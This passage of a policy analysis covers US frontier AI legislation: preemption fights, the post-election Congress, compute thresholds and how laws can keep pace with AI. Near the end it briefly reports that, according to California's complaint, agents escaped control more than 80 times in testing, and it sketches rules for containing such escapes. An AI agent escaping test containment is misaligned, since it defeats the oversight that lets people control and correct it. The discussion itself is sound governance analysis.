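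Some large developers support federal regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters. Anthropic's draft would make outside review compulsory and override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. A company can sincerely want industry-wide rules and also prefer a single set that it helped to write.

Opponents of a ceiling value the states' freedom to try different approaches. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own AI bill failed after White House opposition, said in the December debate that three years is "a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections any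 state has. Companies would then have something close to a national standard, and courts could settle any remaining direct conflicts. This is the most attractive solution in principle, but it would require Congress to pass a stricter law than any single state has.

The White House also wants a national standard, but a light one, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for "minimally burdensome" rules. Its June executive order on early access to models expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, and the accord that President Trump signed with six companies in September is voluntary too. King & Spalding report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed with industry a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under federal supervision. The best argument for the voluntary approach is that officials can test models under an agreement now, whereas the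 FRONTIER Act's verifiers might not start work for two years or more. Defenders also warn that mandatory rules could slow American companies in their competition with China.

That argument supports starting with voluntary tests, but not cancelling state laws. The administration has tried to do both. The Justice Department has a task force against state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that some of these laws are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. If the administration succeeded in cancelling state laws before Congress acted, frontier developers could lose their state duties without gaining federal ones.

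### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the seat count at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

The election result makes it less likely that Congress will pass a bill that treats federal standards as a maximum. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in the new House, has said he would reject such a bill, and he is drafting his own on testing, audits and disclosure. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, also won a seat, and wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Even before the election, a broad ban on state laws had little support in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from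 a budget bill.

Bills that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take office in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and join other AI bills in a package for a December vote. On 16 September Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Lieu still wanted to pass his kill switch bill before the session ended. But by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte.

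Republicans and Democrats are still working together on other plans. On the same day as Trahan's revision, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a broad AI safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is a Utah Republican, and the other two are Democrats. Beyer will also help lead a new bipartisan group on AI safety, which more than two dozen House members have joined.

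Democrats will need Republican votes to pass any of these proposals. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats may therefore have to choose between a stricter bill that Trump vetoes and a milder one that he signs. If the milder bill contained a ceiling, states could not pass stricter laws to make up for its weaknesses.

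## How can legal requirements keep pace with AI?

Congress will have to start again on its frontier AI bills in 2027, and any law it passes will soon apply to models that didn't exist when the law was written. Some provisions should last, such as a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, which makes as much sense for future models as for present ones. But a numerical threshold for deciding which models the law covers may become outdated.

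### Why compute thresholds become outdated

Legislators want to regulate risky models, but a developer cannot measure a model's risk before training it. A compute threshold avoids this problem by treating computation as a sign of capability and capability as a sign of risk, so *Legal Considerations* describes it as a proxy for a proxy.

Training compute is still a useful measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, and argues that no other measure was better suited to identifying the general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny.

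Better training methods weaken the link between computation and capability. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, partly because computing got cheaper and partly because methods improved. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 6 × 10^24, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's.

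The link between capability and risk weakens too. One developer may train a very capable model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, while another trains a small biological model that can do little outside biology but is dangerous if misused. President Biden's 2023 executive order accounted for such small models by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

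A fixed threshold can miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, including some whose models are now far behind the frontier.

Updating a numerical threshold often may not be enough to keep a rule effective. The US government raised the threshold for its export controls on supercomputers from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2000. But by the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold of this kind would have worked. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

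An outdated compute threshold does less damage if it only decides which models get further scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) recommends using thresholds this way, with a mechanism for updating them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a similar two-stage system, in which tests of dangerous capabilities decide whether a developer may release a model. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to test it but can still release it. However, the system still doesn't require tests for a dangerous model below the threshold.

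### How far could AI advance while the law changes?

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete 50% of the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

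If the length keeps doubling every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 4) over the months officials take to change a legal text. The durations in this table are illustrative assumptions.

| Legal change | Assumed duration | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending a statute | 24 months | 6 | 64 times |
| Agency rulemaking | 18 months | 4.5 | About 23 times |
| Revising a code | 9 months | 2.25 | About 5 times |
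| Issuing an emergency order | 1 month | 0.25 | About 1.2 times |

A legislature that began an amendment when models could do 16-hour tasks would finish when they could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work.

Risk does not grow in proportion to task length. A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long might be no more dangerous if its developer's safeguards improved as fast, or much more dangerous if it gained one critical ability along the way. The forecast is also uncertain, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and its series for 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, task length would grow about 11 times during the two-year amendment.

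The durations vary just as much. New York amended its AI law in about three months, while the US workplace safety regulator has taken nearly eight years on average to issue a new standard. The table is therefore most useful for comparing instruments. On these assumptions, models change so much in the time it takes to amend a statute that legislators should avoid statutory provisions that depend closely on what current models can do.

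The table also leaves out the time officials need to notice a problem. If they took six months to learn of a new danger and one month to issue an order, task length would have more than tripled in the meantime. Export controls on AI chips ran into a similar delay. After the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply with the new rules and kept selling there. The department closed the gap with a fast-tracked rule in October 2023, a year after the original restrictions.

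### Writing definitions that last

*Legal Considerations* notes that Congress can put a general definition in the statute, where it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, and let an agency add and revise the technical details.

A broad definition can also adapt without amendment. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. The bill would therefore have covered smaller models as training methods improved. Legislators later replaced this alternative with the $100 million cost condition, which excluded cheaper models but removed a safeguard against missing dangerous ones.

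Under the earlier wording, somebody has to decide which models perform as well as a 2024 model. This is difficult because performance tests are harder to agree on than a count of operations, and developers usually can't run them until training is over.

Rules could also define a frontier model by how little anyone knows about it. US chemicals law does something like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and treats any chemical that isn't on the list as new. An AI regulator could remove models from the frontier category once it understood them. But it would need a test for understanding, and under pressure it could decide too soon that it understood a model.

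Very specific legal definitions can quickly become outdated. The Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992, was obsolete in less than six years. It required makers of digital recording devices to pay royalties. Legislators expected digital tape recorders to become common, and their definition of a digital musical recording excluded recordings on computer hard drives. Consumers turned to MP3 files instead, and when record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover the player.

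*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests stating a law's purpose in its text, so that judges can interpret an outdated term in light of what the legislature wanted. This takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence on how well it works, and a judge cannot read "10^26" as "10^25" even if the lower number would serve the purpose better.

### Who may change the number?

According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary of commerce to review the coverage thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

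The clause partly contradicts itself. It requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to account for more efficient training methods when doing so. More efficient methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the clause doesn't allow that.

There are two arguments for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross a fixed threshold, and raising it protects them. The ban on lowering it also prevents officials from extending the law to new companies without a vote in Congress. But protecting small companies this way matters less under the FRONTIER Act, because most of its duties already apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

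Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed keeping the decision in Congress. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a committee in September 2025.

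Under the bill, the secretary of energy could propose a broader or narrower definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Both houses would have to pass the resolution, and the president would normally have to sign it. The secretary's staff could do the technical work, which might save Congress some time, but the resolution would be about as hard to pass as any other law.

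The EU's AI Act makes updating easier. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, and can add benchmarks and other indicators, in response to developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas the American bill requires legislators to act before a change takes effect. The EU threshold also matters less than the American one, because the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

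### Reviews, expiry dates and best practice

A law can also require officials to check regularly whether their rules still work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and make any updates that seemed necessary. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that US agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, though reviews often work well in other countries. An official can comply by finishing a review and changing nothing. Requiring officials to publish their reasons, as the FRONTIER Act does for thresholds but not for its yearly review, would at least let critics respond to those reasons.

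A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which puts pressure on the legislature to review it. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years. Supporters of renewal would have to show that the programme had been useful, and Congress could rewrite the definition at the same time. But if Congress were deadlocked, useful testing could end without Congress deciding to end it. The bill also bans releasing a model without taking part in the programme, and that ban has no expiry date of its own, so it is unclear how it would apply once the programme ended. A court would probably not read it as a permanent ban on new models, but Congress should specify in the bill what happens to the ban.

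Whether a sunset clause weakens the law depends on which provisions expire. The first draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill limited its preemption of state laws to three years, after which the states would have regained their power to regulate.

Laws that refer to best practice can keep pace with AI without a new vote or a deadline for revising them. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" methods. If a better test became standard, developers would have to explain how they use it, even if the rule itself hadn't changed. But practices take time to become widely accepted, and if all companies lower their standards, the legal standard may fall too. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its own view of good practice.

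The bill has a stronger mechanism for keeping its private verifiers up to date. A verifier must explain in its licence application how its methods will keep up with new technology, and the regulator's rules must provide for revoking the licence if those methods become obsolete. This gives the verifier a financial reason to update its methods. The regulator still has to recognise that a method is obsolete, which takes expertise it may not have.

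Emergency orders are the fastest way to update requirements but also the most limited, since those under the FRONTIER Act would lapse within 90 days unless renewed. An order could deal with one dangerous model while officials work on a lasting rule. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of that model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by releasing a slightly altered copy. If officials never wrote a lasting rule, the secretary would have to keep finding that the risk is imminent or let the order lapse.

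### Rules that are easy to tighten are often easy to loosen

| Device | Direction of change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act power over thresholds | Looser only | Thresholds stay the same |
| New definition under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Either | Definition stays the same |
| EU delegated act on the compute threshold | Either | Threshold stays the same |
| Yearly review of FRONTIER Act framework rules | Either | Rules stay the same |
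| Seven-year sunset on testing | Looser only | Programme ends |
| Reference to widely accepted practice | Either | Standard follows industry practice |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Stricter only, for a limited time | Order lapses |

President Biden's executive order was one of the most adaptable texts on frontier AI because it required the Commerce Department to update its definition of a powerful model regularly, but President Trump revoked the whole order 15 months later. South Korea's government used a delegated power to set criteria that no existing model met. The protection offered by a power to update rules depends on the officials who hold it, and since *Slaughter* a US president can probably dismiss the heads of most agencies that might resist.

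Legislators could respond by allowing regulators only to tighten rules, but regulators then couldn't fix a law that covers too much. In 2011 Nevada became the first US state to pass a law on driverless cars, and its definition accidentally included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. A law that imposes pointless duties on many companies also gives its opponents a good argument for abolishing it.

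A better solution is to allow changes in both directions but make loosening harder than tightening. A regulator could lower a compute threshold at once for six months while it consulted the public, but would need to publish evidence and wait for legislators' approval before raising it. Small developers would bear some of the burden of mistakes, which is tolerable if the threshold only triggers testing and reporting, but much less so if it triggers a ban. The duties themselves, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents, should stay in the statute, where an official cannot remove them.

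### When should principles become rules?

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with principles and probably move towards rules as safety practices mature. The pace of AI supports starting with principles, because detailed rules written in the first year could soon be useless. But it is also an argument against this approach, because a three-year stage of broad principles would span nine doublings at the four-month rate, and by its end regulators might have learned mostly about models that nobody used any more.

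The proposal therefore works best for knowledge that still applies from one model to the next. Methods for protecting model weights or isolating agents during a test may stay useful longer than a list of biology questions. Regulators should tighten such requirements one at a time as evidence arrives, instead of moving the whole law to a new stage.

Legislatures also need to know when to act. They could set a date, which companies can plan for, but it may come before anyone knows what to require. They could wait for a serious incident, but then somebody has to be harmed first. Or they could wait until experts agree, but that gives companies that dislike the rule a reason to keep disagreeing. The worst trigger would be the regulator's readiness, because a government that didn't want the rule could delay it by underfunding the regulator.

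Combining these triggers avoids some of their weaknesses. For example, a statute on agents that escape from tests might first require developers to contain their agents and report every escape. After 20 reports, or one year if that came first, the regulator would have to publish which precautions had failed. If two independent teams then found that the same precautions worked, the regulator would have six months to make them compulsory or explain publicly why not. These numbers are illustrative, but 20 reports is not a high threshold, since according to California's complaint, OpenAI alone lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

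The same problem arises when a government begins with a voluntary code. Canada's temporary code on generative AI remained in place after the bill meant to replace it failed, and Britain, which began with non-statutory principles, still has no law on frontier developers. In both countries, legislation depended on a future government finding the time and the votes to pass it. The EU and South Korea instead passed laws that included starting dates, and their main duties for developers took effect, although South Korea's applied to no existing model. These four cases can't prove that the dates made the difference, since the EU and South Korea may have been more determined to regulate.

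A legislature can make delay less attractive by deciding in advance what happens if officials miss the deadline. Under SB 1047's default threshold, the state agency could not have suspended the law by doing nothing. The Commission's power to replace a failed code with common rules had a similar effect. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is weaker because it would require the secretary of energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, but Congress could ignore every version until the programme expired.

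A legislature can always postpone a deadline it has set, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems. But the European Parliament and the Council had to pass an amending law in public to do so, whereas ministers in Canada and Britain could let their plans lapse without a vote.
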